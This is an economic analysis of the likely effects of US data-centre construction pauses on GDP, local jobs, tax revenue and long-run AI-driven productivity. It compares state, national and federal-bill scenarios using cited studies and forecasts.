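Six months into the pause, 40 per cent of the normal construction work has disappeared, because nobody has started the projects that would have begun since. That is also the average loss over the first year, and in the second year nearly all of the work is gone. Server purchases continue as normal for 15 months, because every site due to open in that time was already under construction when the pause began. They then stop, which removes 75 per cent of the second year's purchases.

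So in the first year the pause affects only buildings and power equipment. Spending falls by about $150 billion, and the lost output equals 0.4 per cent of GDP before offsets. The loss rises to 1.3 per cent in the second year. If *k* is in the range given above and the total value of shares falls by $3 trillion to $6 trillion and stays down, GDP is 0.4 to 0.8 per cent lower in the first year than it would have been without the pause, and 0.5 to 1.5 per cent lower in the second.

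Companies would see a law pausing data centre construction coming and rush to start building before it took effect. That would raise output before the pause and postpone some of the loss.

#### A national halt that includes work under way

All spending on new capacity stops on the first day and stays at zero for two years. This removes $1.2 trillion of spending a year and, before offsets, output worth 1.4 per cent of GDP. Share prices fall by $5 trillion to $10 trillion, which lowers consumer spending by another 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of GDP. With the same values of *k* as before, GDP is 1.1 to 2.6 per cent lower in the first year and 0.6 to 1.9 per cent lower in the second.

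The federal moratorium bill would probably do more damage than this, because it also covers upgrades and exports. In an ordinary halt, Nvidia could still earn money from its chip designs by selling chips abroad, but the bill would prevent nearly all such sales. Counting this design income, CCIA estimates that 65 cents of each dollar spent on a data centre is American output. On that basis, the loss before offsets would be 2.3 per cent of GDP instead of 1.4, not counting lost sales to existing foreign customers.

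A halt could also cause a credit crisis, because owners of half-finished buildings would have no rent to repay their loans. The scenario leaves this out. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that complicated ownership structures already hide some of the debt, and that many projects depend on the same few tenants.

| | State pauses | National pause on new starts | National halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | 5 GW, for one year | All new projects | All new projects and work under way |
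| Spending lost, first year | $205bn | $150bn | $1.2tn |
| US output lost before offsets, first year | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| US output lost before offsets, second year | None | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| *k*, first year | 0.25–1 | 0.6–1.5 | 0.6–1.5 |
| *k*, second year | – | 0.3–1 | 0.3–1 |
| Lasting fall in share prices | None | $3–6tn | $5–10tn |
| GDP compared with no restriction, first year | 0.1–0.2% lower | 0.4–0.8% lower | 1.1–2.6% lower |
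| GDP compared with no restriction, second year | Up to 0.2% higher | 0.5–1.5% lower | 0.6–1.9% lower |

### How the scenarios compare with other estimates

CCIA modelled a smaller shock to the same industry, a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers for data centres. It calculated that the tariff would raise construction costs by 15.6 per cent and that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad about 20 per cent of what they planned for 2026–2030. It put the damage at $90 billion a year, or 0.29 per cent of GDP, and 243,000 jobs.

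The method used here gives almost the same answer for a 20 per cent loss of construction, 0.28 per cent before offsets. The agreement is mostly luck. CCIA starts from a much smaller build-out, about $450 billion a year, but assumes that each dollar of lost spending lowers GDP by a full dollar. Applying that one-for-one rule to a halt of $1.2 trillion would give a loss of 3.6 per cent of GDP. That figure is suspect because it leaves out the Fed's response and every alternative use of the workers and money.

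The 20 per cent estimate is also less certain than the precise tariff arithmetic makes it look. CCIA assumed that hyperscalers paying from their own cash would cut or move 10 per cent of their plans, while independent developers who rely on debt would lose 40 per cent. The independent developers would plausibly lose more, because borrowed money and thin margins leave them less room to absorb a shock. But the percentages themselves are assumptions, and CCIA is a lobby group with an interest in a large number.

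Aldasoro and colleagues looked at six earlier investment booms, including Japanese commercial property in the 1980s, Australian mining in the 2000s and American technology in the 1990s. In the year after a boom ended, GDP growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower than during the boom. The slowdown was largest after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to the economy.

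An average of 1 point falls between the two national scenarios, which is mildly reassuring. But other events caused some of the slowdown after the booms. The American oil boom of the 1970s ended in 1981, when the Fed was holding interest rates very high to bring down inflation, and Japan's ended with a collapse in land prices that crippled its banks. On the other hand, AI investment was only about 1 per cent of GDP on the narrow measure that Aldasoro and colleagues used for mid-2025, and companies have greatly increased their spending since. The researchers also warn that a stock-market correction could make the effects worse than in past booms.

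### Recession or slower growth

Van Nieuwerburgh made the boldest version of the recession claim, telling Columbia Business School, where he teaches, that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers." According to the school's article, AI infrastructure was driving nearly all US growth by late 2025.

That share of growth is plausible only if imports are not subtracted, and the claim also assumes that nothing would have replaced the spending. Pantheon's figures for the first half of 2025 suggest a much smaller effect. Investment and share prices together added about 0.6 percentage points to growth, which averaged around 2 per cent on the revised data, so without them growth would have been roughly 1.4 per cent. Pantheon concluded that a bust was more likely to bring weaker growth than a recession.

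But Pantheon made that estimate in October 2025, when the boom was about half its present size. The estimate also measures what would happen if spending stopped growing, whereas a legal halt would make spending fall.

If the economy would otherwise grow by 2.5 per cent a year, a national pause on new starts would reduce growth to around 2 per cent in the first year. Growth in the second year would be between 1.8 and 2.4 per cent, because it would be lowered only by the increase in the loss from the first year. The slowdown would be noticeable, but it would not be a recession unless something else went wrong at the same time.

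A halt to work under way is more dangerous. Growth in the first year would be between 1.4 per cent and slightly below zero. The first quarter would be very bad, because the spending would disappear all at once. If output worth 1.4 per cent of GDP vanished in that quarter, annualised growth would be 5.6 points lower, and the economy would shrink even if it had been growing at 4 per cent. Whether this became a recession would depend on whether the fall spread beyond construction and technology before lower interest rates had time to work. With a sound banking system and a quick response from the Fed, the economy might well avoid one. Under the federal bill, with its export ban, a recession looks more likely than not.

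In the second year of a halt, the economy would probably grow about half a percentage point faster than it would have without one, as workers and money moved into other parts of the economy. Output would still be lower than without the halt, so strong growth that year would not mean the damage had been undone.

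## Jobs and tax revenue in the places that host data centres

A county that turns away a 50 MW data centre probably gives up a couple of hundred permanent jobs at most, a larger number of construction jobs for a year or two, and around $20 million a year in local tax. The tax is usually the bigger loss, though some local governments give most of it away in tax breaks. Most of the thousands of jobs per site that the industry forecasts are temporary or at other firms.

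### Which jobs a figure counts

Estimates of US data-centre employment differ by a factor of about 200 because they count different workers. Food & Water Watch's *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026) estimates that data centres had as few as 23,000 permanent jobs in 2024. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, puts employment in the whole data-processing and hosting industry at more than 500,000, but many of those people work in ordinary offices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in talking points for its allies, claims 4.7 million jobs by including construction and the supply chain.

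Large hyperscale data centres need thousands of builders but often employ only dozens to a few hundred people once they open, according to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026). *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, a magazine article by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, gives the example of Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, an investment of over $2.5 billion. The campus had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak and has created more than 300 operations jobs.

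Statewide forecasts often add temporary and permanent jobs together. Szalinski and Dougherty (2026), in *New data centers could create more than 120K Illinois jobs*, reported that a study of Illinois predicted more than 120,000 jobs from the data centres expected there over the next decade, but most would be temporary.

### How a model multiplies jobs

Most industry figures also include jobs at other businesses, which economists usually estimate with an input-output model. The model is a large table of what each industry buys from every other industry for each dollar it sells. When a data centre opens, the model adds the jobs at its suppliers, then at their suppliers, and in many versions also the jobs that depend on all these workers' spending. In simplified form, if *D* people work at the data centre and each job supports *m* more in the next round, then

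$$\text{total jobs} = D\,(1 + m + m^2 + \dots) = \frac{D}{1-m}$$

If *m* is 0.5, 100 direct jobs lead to a total of 200 jobs, and if *m* is 0.8, the total is 500. *Economic, Environmental, and Social Impacts of Data Centers in the United States*, a 2023 study by the accounting firm PwC, found more than six other jobs for each direct one, which requires an *m* of about 0.86. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, paid for that study and for PwC's follow-up, *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026).

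The model adds a job whenever spending rises but never subtracts the job the new worker left. If a data centre hires an electrician from a hospital and the hospital cannot replace her, the model records a new job although the county has no more people employed than before. Hicks calls this a gross figure and argues that policy should depend on the net one. The gross and net figures are close only if the people hired would otherwise have been out of work or living elsewhere.

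Job multipliers are larger for the whole country than for one county because they include jobs at suppliers in other states. The assumption that the workers hired would otherwise be idle is also less plausible nationally, so the largest multipliers are the least reliable guides to net jobs.

### Employment in counties that gained data centres

Economists can avoid these assumptions by comparing employment in counties that received data centres with employment in counties that did not. But developers choose where to build. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (May 2026), Bahar and Wright found that employment in counties that later received data centres grew by 13.6 per cent between 2003 and 2007, when none of them yet had a large one, against 7.8 per cent in other counties. Economists who ignore this difference will credit data centres with growth that would have happened anyway.

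Bahar and Wright have produced three very different estimates, and most of the difference seems to come from the choice of comparison.

- A simple comparison, adjusted only for fixed differences between counties and for national trends, put private employment in host counties 15 per cent higher after a data centre arrived.
- Their preferred estimate in May was 4 to 5 per cent after six years, or about 4,400 jobs in the median host county, with wages up by about 3 per cent. They studied 93 counties that received their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. For each one they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of counties without data centres whose employment had followed the same path beforehand.
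- In August they published much lower results for the Brookings Institution, in *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026). They used about 1,500 facilities and compared them with 52 projects that developers had planned and then cancelled. The gain was roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, and wages did not rise.

The August comparison is the most convincing because places with cancelled projects had also attracted a developer, so they probably had similar power, land, fibre-optic links and prospects. A synthetic control matches a county's past, but developers also look for places they expect to grow.

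The size of the August estimate is also easier to believe. A hyperscale campus typically has 50 to 200 operations staff. The economist Enrico Moretti and a colleague estimated that each new job in an industry that sells outside its area supports about 1.6 other local jobs, or 2.5 in high-tech industries. That would give 130 to 700 jobs per campus, including the operations staff. About half of the 93 counties in the May paper had more than one large data centre, but 4,400 jobs would still be a lot.

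The comparison group has only 52 cancelled projects, and developers did not cancel at random. If they tended to withdraw from places with weak grids or organised opposition, those places may differ from the counties where projects went ahead. Employment statistics also record where people work, which may not be where they live. In SAN's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, Wright said that data-centre jobs often go to outsiders, especially in rural areas: "They're not hiring the local electricians to run them."

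#### Other comparisons

*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026) examined all 254 Texas counties from 2000 to 2024 and found no lasting gain in information or professional jobs from data centres, and only a brief rise in construction employment. It concludes that Texas's tax incentives are an inefficient way to create local jobs.

That result is compatible with Bahar and Wright's 100 to 200 jobs. In a county the size of Dallas, with well over a million jobs, a gain of 150 would be almost impossible to detect. In earlier work on the same state, Hicks estimated that each new data centre added 153 data-processing jobs, but he could not rule out zero. The clearest effect he found was about 195 jobs in non-residential construction.

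The MIT Center for Real Estate studied 1,584 data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023. Local employment rose gradually, reaching about 2.74 extra jobs per megawatt after three to five years (Corbett, 2026, *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*). That is about 137 jobs for a 50 MW site. Most of these jobs were in warehousing, transport and professional services, with little gain for shops and restaurants. The figure is probably too high for the newest AI sites, which use far more power per building but don't employ proportionally more staff.

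Two other groups of researchers found clearer gains. One group, Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech, wrote in Fortune (2026) that employment rose by about 0.9 per cent in the three years after a county's first data centre opened. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* gives their average effect as 3.5 per cent, presumably over a longer period or from another version of the work. In both accounts, rural counties gained much less than cities. Yue and Zeng compared host counties with similar counties that had no data centre, so their estimates could be too high if developers chose places with better prospects.

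*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove that bias. It predicts each county's data-centre growth from the industry's growth abroad and two county characteristics that could not have changed in response to the boom: distance from long-haul fibre routes and share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980. It then uses only this predicted growth to estimate the local effects, and finds that total employment, construction employment and house prices all rose.

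The 1980 measure is weak because cities with many graduates did well after 1995 for many reasons unrelated to data centres. The revised *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* replaces both measures with network access points and terrain that made fibre routes cheap to build. The estimates still show employment rising. Some lasting gain therefore seems likely, but most estimates that can be expressed per project or per typical county are a few hundred jobs or fewer.

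### The Chamber of Commerce's forecast

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposes restrictions, claims in *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) that a 50 MW data centre supports more than 5,200 jobs a year during two years of construction, and then 740 jobs a year for 20 years.

The Chamber used REMI PI+, a commercial model that includes input-output tables. It is better than a plain multiplier because it also lets wages, prices and migration respond to new spending. But its results are still simulated, and the Chamber did not check them against counties that already have data centres.

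The forecast of 740 lasting jobs is more than five times what MIT's figure implies for a site of the same size. Part of the gap is geographical. The press release for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026) says the 740 jobs are statewide, although the full report's web page calls them "local". The release also says that the data centre keeps 750 additional people in the state's labour force. Nearly all the jobs in the model therefore seem to go to people who would otherwise have lived elsewhere or not worked, which is the most favourable case for the state.

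The construction figures look high too. At Van Nieuwerburgh's costs, the building and power supply for 50 MW come to about $650 million, including materials from other states and countries. The Chamber's estimate of the gain in state GDP during construction is larger than that, so the Chamber must have assumed a more expensive building, large knock-on effects or both.

| Source | Evidence | Lasting jobs |
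|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | Host counties against synthetic controls | About 4,400 in the median host county |
| Bahar and Wright, August 2026 | Data centres against cancelled projects | 100–200 in a typical county |
| Hicks and colleagues | Texas counties with and without data centres | No detectable gain |
| MIT study, reported by Corbett | 1,584 data centres | 137 for 50 MW |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Simulation | 740 across the state for 50 MW |

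### How a data centre pays local tax

The owner of a data centre can pay three main taxes to state and local governments. Every year the owner pays property tax on the land and building and, in some states, a tax on equipment, including the servers. The owner pays sales tax once, when buying the equipment, and most of it usually goes to the state. New York, Ohio and Illinois do not tax business equipment, so their local governments rely on taxing land and buildings.

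By Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures, a 50 MW site has $650 million of buildings and power equipment and $1.4 billion of servers and networking. To see how much the equipment tax matters, suppose a county taxes the building at 0.8 per cent and equipment at 4 per cent, close to the rates in Loudoun County, Virginia. The assessor values the servers at half their cost in the first year and takes off another tenth of the cost each year after that.

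| Year | Tax on building | Tax on servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5m | $28m | $33m |
| 2 | $5m | $22m | $28m |
| 3 | $5m | $17m | $22m |
| 4 | $5m | $11m | $16m |
| 5 | $5m | $6m | $11m |
| All five years | $26m | $84m | $110m |

The average tax revenue is $22 million a year. The Chamber's forecasts for a mid-sized site are similar, at $114 million over five years in Prince William County, Virginia, $111 million in Fulton County, Georgia, and $96 million in Franklin County, Ohio. Its forecast for Dallas County, Texas, is higher, at $174 million. The Chamber's tax forecasts are therefore more believable than its job forecasts.

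Tax revenue falls by two-thirds in five years if the company never replaces its servers. A county that hires teachers with the first year's revenue is relying on the company to keep buying new ones.

#### Loudoun County

Loudoun has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. They bring the county roughly $900 million a year in tax, more than a third of its general revenue, while making little demand on schools or social services. Loudoun has cut its property tax rate from over $1.20 per $100 of value in the early 2010s to around $0.80. Without data centres, homeowners would have to pay much more tax or accept fewer services.

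Promoters elsewhere use Loudoun as a model. A meeting packet from the Columbia County Board of County Commissioners (2026), in Florida, cites a Northern Virginia industry group's report on Loudoun as proof that data centres pay well and put little strain on services. But Loudoun was an early hub of the commercial internet, and companies still pay a premium to be near its networks. Bahar and Wright left Northern Virginia out of their May analysis because its advantages made it a poor guide to other places.

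A rural county could still gain a lot, because $22 million a year in tax revenue would be a large part of many small counties' budgets, even if few residents got jobs at the site. A ban there could take more money from schools than from local workers.

That gain depends on the county collecting the tax. A campus in Abilene, Texas, received an 85 per cent discount on property tax for 20 years and employs 57 people, according to Boring, who writes for the property firm Kidder Mathews. The same discount would cut the $22 million in the illustration to about $3 million.

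### What the exemptions cost

At least 35 states offer tax breaks specifically for data centres, and the largest is usually an exemption from sales tax on servers. Where the tax rate is 6 per cent, the owner of a 50 MW site saves $84 million on $1.4 billion of equipment, and saves more each time it replaces the chips.

Virginia's tax exemption for data centres cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 financial year, or $1.9 billion counting local sales tax, according to figures from the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First cited in AIER's *Plan of Record*. Loudoun collects the property tax, while taxpayers across Virginia bear most of the cost of the exemption. Public Citizen put the cost of the Texas exemption at $1.1 billion in 2025, and Hicks and colleagues cite a projection of $9 billion by 2030.

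Some of these tax breaks, such as Abilene's discount, reduce local revenue, although the Chamber claims in its talking points that such breaks are usually at state level and "do not impact local revenue". Virginia's local governments also give up about $300 million a year in sales tax, and Illinois exempts data centres from local as well as state sales tax.

#### The cost per job

Good Jobs First estimates that Illinois gave up about $1.4 million in tax revenue for each of the 339 jobs created by $5.4 billion of data-centre investment. The number of projects with the state's tax exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024, but the state's annual report stopped giving the yearly revenue loss in the 2023 financial year, as Fortune (2026) reported. At least 14 states do not disclose their losses at all.

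Food & Water Watch's low count of 23,000 permanent jobs nationwide allows a rough estimate of Virginia's cost per job. If Virginia has a quarter of those jobs, in line with its share of all facilities, the state's annual cost of $1.6 billion is about $280,000 per job. A higher job count would lower this figure. But official counts can be too high. Boring reports that Georgia's state audit first credited the exemption there with 5,471 operations jobs and later corrected this to 1,641.

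These figures are calculated as if every job resulted from the tax break. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 34 estimates of how often business incentives decide where a company locates, and the typical estimate was about 12 per cent of the time. If that held for Illinois, each job the exemption actually brought in would have cost nearly $12 million. Bahar and Wright also argue that most hyperscale projects would have gone ahead without incentives, because incentives equal only about 2 per cent of construction investment and companies care more about power, land and fibre. For colocation sites, whose owners rent space to other companies, they put incentives at about 62 per cent of investment.

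Virginia's legislative auditors reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2019, estimating that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it. Data centre companies may be unusually sensitive to a tax on servers, since they buy so many and can often choose between several states. If the auditors were right, Virginia could never have collected most of the $1.6 billion, but if Bartik's 12 per cent applies, the state gave up about $1.4 billion on projects it would have had anyway.

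A ban would not recover this money under either estimate, because companies would not buy servers in the state for a blocked project. Only ending the exemption could bring in revenue, which would come from companies that still chose to build.

### A local loss and a national one

A county with typical prospects that blocks a 50 MW project probably gives up 100 to 200 lasting jobs, some construction work, and $3 million to $22 million a year in tax, depending on the discount. It also avoids any noise, water use or higher electricity bills the site would have imposed on neighbours. Localities that block data centres therefore usually do lose jobs and revenue, but the jobs are few and the revenue depends heavily on terms the county can negotiate.

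The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026) warns that New York will lose jobs, investment and tax revenue, and will depend more on surrounding jurisdictions. But if those jurisdictions host the data centres instead, most of the jobs, investment and tax revenue will go to them.

The country can still lose when a project moves from a county with high unemployment to one where builders are already busy. A job is worth more in the first county because the person hired might otherwise have had no work.

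Lost local tax revenue should not be added to the national loss. When a data centre pays a county $22 million in tax, the money comes from its owners or customers, and the payment does not raise national output. Losing that revenue can force a county to close a school library without changing GDP.

County studies cannot establish the national effect, because the counties they use for comparison may be the ones that lost the projects. In May, Bahar and Wright tested whether host counties were taking jobs from neighbouring counties and found small gains there instead. This is some evidence against local poaching, but it comes from the method whose main estimate they later cut sharply. The test would also miss losses in more distant places, for example if Ohio lost a project to Georgia.

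A state can have more at stake than a county or the country. Cobler (2026), in *Democratic gains unlikely to slow economic "Texas Miracle"*, reported that economists attributed Texas's success to factors largely unrelated to which party runs the state. Texas also grew quickly for decades before the AI boom, so its long-run growth is unlikely to depend on data centres.

Texas's construction industry is more exposed to a freeze. If companies built the 18 GW that Barkin and colleagues expect in the state in 2028, the buildings and power equipment would cost about $230 billion. If a third to a half of that paid for work done in Texas, the spending there would equal around 3 to 4 per cent of the state's roughly $3 trillion economy. Much of that capacity will probably arrive late even without a freeze, but a long freeze could cause a noticeable slump in Texas while other states picked up some of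 the work.

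## Long-run growth and the computing capacity forgone

A two-year national halt to data-centre construction would probably lower US GDP in 2030 by a few tenths of a per cent if AI raises productivity as little as sceptical economists expect, and by several per cent if AI takes over much office work. Pauses by individual states would make almost no difference by then. The national range is wide because forecasts of AI's economic effects differ far more than estimates of the construction boom.

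### Building data centres and running them

The short-run loss from idle builders and suppliers fades as they find other work. Any long-run loss would come from lacking the computing that the unbuilt sites would have supplied. It would occur only if a halt left Americans with less computing, the shortage made AI more expensive or slowed its progress, and businesses produced less because they used less AI.

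Running a data centre also adds to GDP directly. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP through the services they sell as companies have spent on building them. Chip rents provide a rough check on this. A one-gigawatt data centre holds about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, based on the ratio in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median posted rent for the newest generation of chips at $5.45 an hour per chip in November. At that price, a fully rented gigawatt would bring in about $23 billion a year. Long contracts are usually cheaper, and at half the price it would bring in about $11 billion a year. Building the same gigawatt makes a one-time addition of about $16 billion to American output.

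Data centres' rental income overstates the lasting gain to the economy. When an American bank rents chips and produces nothing extra with them, the data centre's income comes out of the bank's profits and GDP does not rise. GDP also does not deduct the value equipment loses as it wears out. If the $28 billion of servers in a gigawatt of data-centre capacity last five or six years, they lose about $5 billion of value a year.

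### Moving the computing abroad

A company that cannot build data centres in the United States can build or rent them abroad. Training can move easily, but Collyns argues that inference, which makes up most AI computing, has to stay close to users.

Most inference could probably run abroad without the delay causing problems. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between New York and London takes around 70 milliseconds, and one between New York and the Gulf states perhaps 200. Few chatbot users would notice an extra fifth of a second. An AI agent running in the Gulf states that called American software 100 times in a row would lose 20 seconds on a job that might take half an hour. Fraud checks need a fast reply, but companies could reserve American sites for them and send less urgent work abroad. Self-driving cars steer using on-board computers.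 Montreal is much closer to New York than Texas is, so a site in Montreal would add no noticeable delay.

Finding enough sites abroad would be harder. In Van Nieuwerburgh's central projection, the United States adds about 30 GW a year, so during a two-year halt companies would have to find room abroad for about 60 GW, more than all the data-centre capacity the country has today. Some obvious host countries are short of power or, like Ireland, have had pauses of their own. Some hospitals, banks and government agencies could not send their data abroad. It would be optimistic to expect foreign sites to replace half of the lost capacity by 2030, and the federal moratorium bill would prevent most of that replacement by banning exports of the hardware.

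If the computing moves abroad, American users keep most of the benefit. The United States loses the output from running the sites, although profits that flow back to American owners still count in its national income.

#### More computing from existing sites

Owners could also replace old chips in existing data centres. *NVIDIA B300 Maths*, published by AI Tech Connect, cites figures from Nvidia and SemiAnalysis that a GB300 system can do up to 50 times as much work per megawatt as the Nvidia Hopper generation it replaces. Nvidia has an interest in reporting a large gain, but even a small fraction of it would add useful computing capacity.

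Many older buildings cannot take the new equipment. A traditional server rack draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, while a rack of modern AI chips draws 80 to 120 and needs liquid cooling. Owners would also have replaced some of their chips even without a halt, so only the extra replacements offset the lost computing capacity. Still, a halt that allows upgrades would reduce computing capacity much less than the federal bill, which probably forbids them.

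### Shortages and prices in 2026

Computing capacity was scarce for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) blamed the shortage for outages at Anthropic and for OpenAI's cancellation of some products.

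Contract rents for Nvidia's top chips, the B300 and GB300, fell by 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026), a Chinese news report on SemiAnalysis data. SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply: more than 600 MW from an Nvidia programme, up to 3 GW that SpaceX is building, and about 300 MW that American export rules had taken away from foreign customers. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were still rising for large clusters with fast links and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. Musk rents out chips, so he has a reason to talk up the market, but he was also trying to rent GB300s for his AI model, Grok.

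Rents seem to respond strongly to supply. Less than 4 GW of new and freed capacity, much of it not yet running, apparently lowered them by a tenth. A national halt would remove about 30 GW a year, so rents would probably rise steeply.

A halt would raise AI prices by less than chip rents. AI Tech Connect reported that some providers had raised B300 rents by 83 per cent in six months, while each token (a fragment of text, roughly a word) cost as little as one thirty-fifth as much on a GB300 system as on Hopper chips. AI can therefore become cheaper even while chips become more expensive to rent, so a halt would more likely slow the fall in AI prices than reverse it. Even that could matter, because Federal Reserve (2026) staff think the main limit on AI adoption is shifting from building capacity to paying for it.

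A shortage could also slow the development of better models, since AI companies use the same chips for training and for serving customers. Musk said he wanted outside chips for Grok so that SpaceX could train models on all the Colossus 2 capacity it had not rented out. If other developers have similar priorities, customers would feel a shortage before researchers did.

### How much AI raises productivity

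To forecast AI's effect on growth, economists usually estimate what share of the economy's tasks AI can do, what share of those tasks companies will find worth handing over to it, and how much it will cut the cost of each task. They multiply the three to get the gain in productivity.

According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu puts the total gain from AI at less than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Estimates based on how people use Anthropic's Claude models are more than ten times higher. *AI Economics* (2026) finds that the scope of AI is similar in both, at 18 to 20 per cent of all wages. It attributes the gap to the assumed speed-up per task, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times in laboratory experiments and 9 to 12 times in the Claude data.

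The difference in speed-ups explains only part of the gap. A task done ten times as fast takes 90 per cent less time, and one done 1.4 times as fast takes 29 per cent less, so the savings differ by a factor of about three. Most of the rest comes from Acemoglu's assumption that companies will find it worthwhile to automate only about a quarter of the exposed tasks within ten years. That share depends partly on the price of AI, so a shortage of computing could lower the share by raising the price.

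| Estimate | Added growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07 points a year | AI changes about 5% of output in ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 points a year | 40% of labour income is exposed to AI |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 points a year | Depends on how fast companies adopt AI |
| Anthropic's usage data | 0.7–1.8 points a year | AI speeds up tasks 9 to 12 times |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points a year | Widespread adoption over ten years |

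The OECD, Penn Wharton and Goldman figures come from *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a catalogue. The estimates are not strictly comparable because some measure output per worker and others measure productivity after allowing for extra equipment. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's method but assumes that AI affects more occupations and spreads about as fast as the web and cloud computing did.

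Much larger forecasts assume that AI will soon do far more kinds of work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI raises GDP by 1.6 per cent in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in the substantial one and 32 per cent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. The Anthropic Institute, whose parent company benefits from high expectations of AI, published the study. Two other economists, Ben Moll and Alex Imas, dismissed forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

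Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate how much growth would justify the five hyperscalers' investment, assuming that the companies invest only where they expect at least to cover their costs. They find that it would take 5 to 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth in total by 2030. This is a good measure of the companies' expectations but weak evidence that they are right, since investors in earlier booms also spent their own money and some were wrong.

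#### Activity and finished output

Heavier use of AI does not necessarily mean that companies finish more work. SemiAnalysis predicted in spring 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would make more than a fifth of all daily commits (saved changes to software code) by the end of the year, but a commit is only a step towards a product that somebody buys. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found no obvious rise in patents per American researcher by May, and drug approvals were taking as long as before. Patents and approvals lag behind discoveries by years, so these figures would miss a recent improvement.

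If human review or weak demand is holding back output, a modest shortage of computing would do little economic damage at first, because companies would cut their least valuable uses, but the damage may grow later. The International Center for Law & Economics describes a J-curve, in which a new technology absorbs time and money before productivity rises. A halt in 2027 and 2028 could come just as companies learned to turn more code into more products.

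### The loss by 2030

None of these forecasts was designed to measure the effect of a data-centre ban. Korinek and colleagues' model treats computers and all other capital as the same good, so it cannot show the effect of a shortage of chips in particular. A simple formula gives an idea of the size:

$$\text{GDP loss} = A \times \left[1-(1-c)^{e}\right]$$

*A* is the amount AI would otherwise have added to GDP, *c* is the share of computing that US users lose, and *e* is how strongly AI's benefits depend on computing. If *e* is 0.5, which is a guess, users who lose 10 per cent of their computing lose only about 5 per cent of the benefits, because they give up the least valuable work first.

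In the central projection, US capacity grows from 57 GW in 2026 to 240 GW in 2032. If it grew by the same amount each year, it would reach about 179 GW in 2030. A halt through 2027 and 2028 would cut the 2030 figure by a third, to 118 GW. The table shows the loss both if nothing replaces the missing capacity and if foreign sites and upgrades replace half of it.

| Scenario for AI | AI's addition to GDP in 2030 | Loss if half is replaced | Loss if nothing is replaced |
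|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Substantial | 8.3% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Extreme | 32% | 2.9% | 6.0% |

The true range is probably wider, because *e* is likely to be higher in the scenarios where AI achieves more. AI Frontiers traces much of the disagreement to whether AI can learn tasks that have no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a patient or choosing whom to hire. Acemoglu thinks AI will struggle with such tasks, in which case extra computing would add little. Korinek expects AI to master harder tasks as companies apply more computing, so a halt would delay the progress on which his large estimates depend. If *e* is 1 and none of the forgone capacity is replaced, the loss in the extreme scenario is 11 per cent of GDP.

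AI could also speed up research, which would make a delay more costly. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030 in every scenario. They call this a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

A state pause that delayed 5 GW of capacity for a year would have almost no effect on this scale, because the capacity would be running well before 2030. A permanent national ban would cost far more than the table shows, because the capacity gap would widen every year.

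### Competition with China

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says New York's pause sets the whole country back in its competition with China. He blames heavy regulation for Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers of computing and other digital technology. The economic version of his argument is that the country with the most computing will sell AI to the rest of the world and raise its own productivity first.

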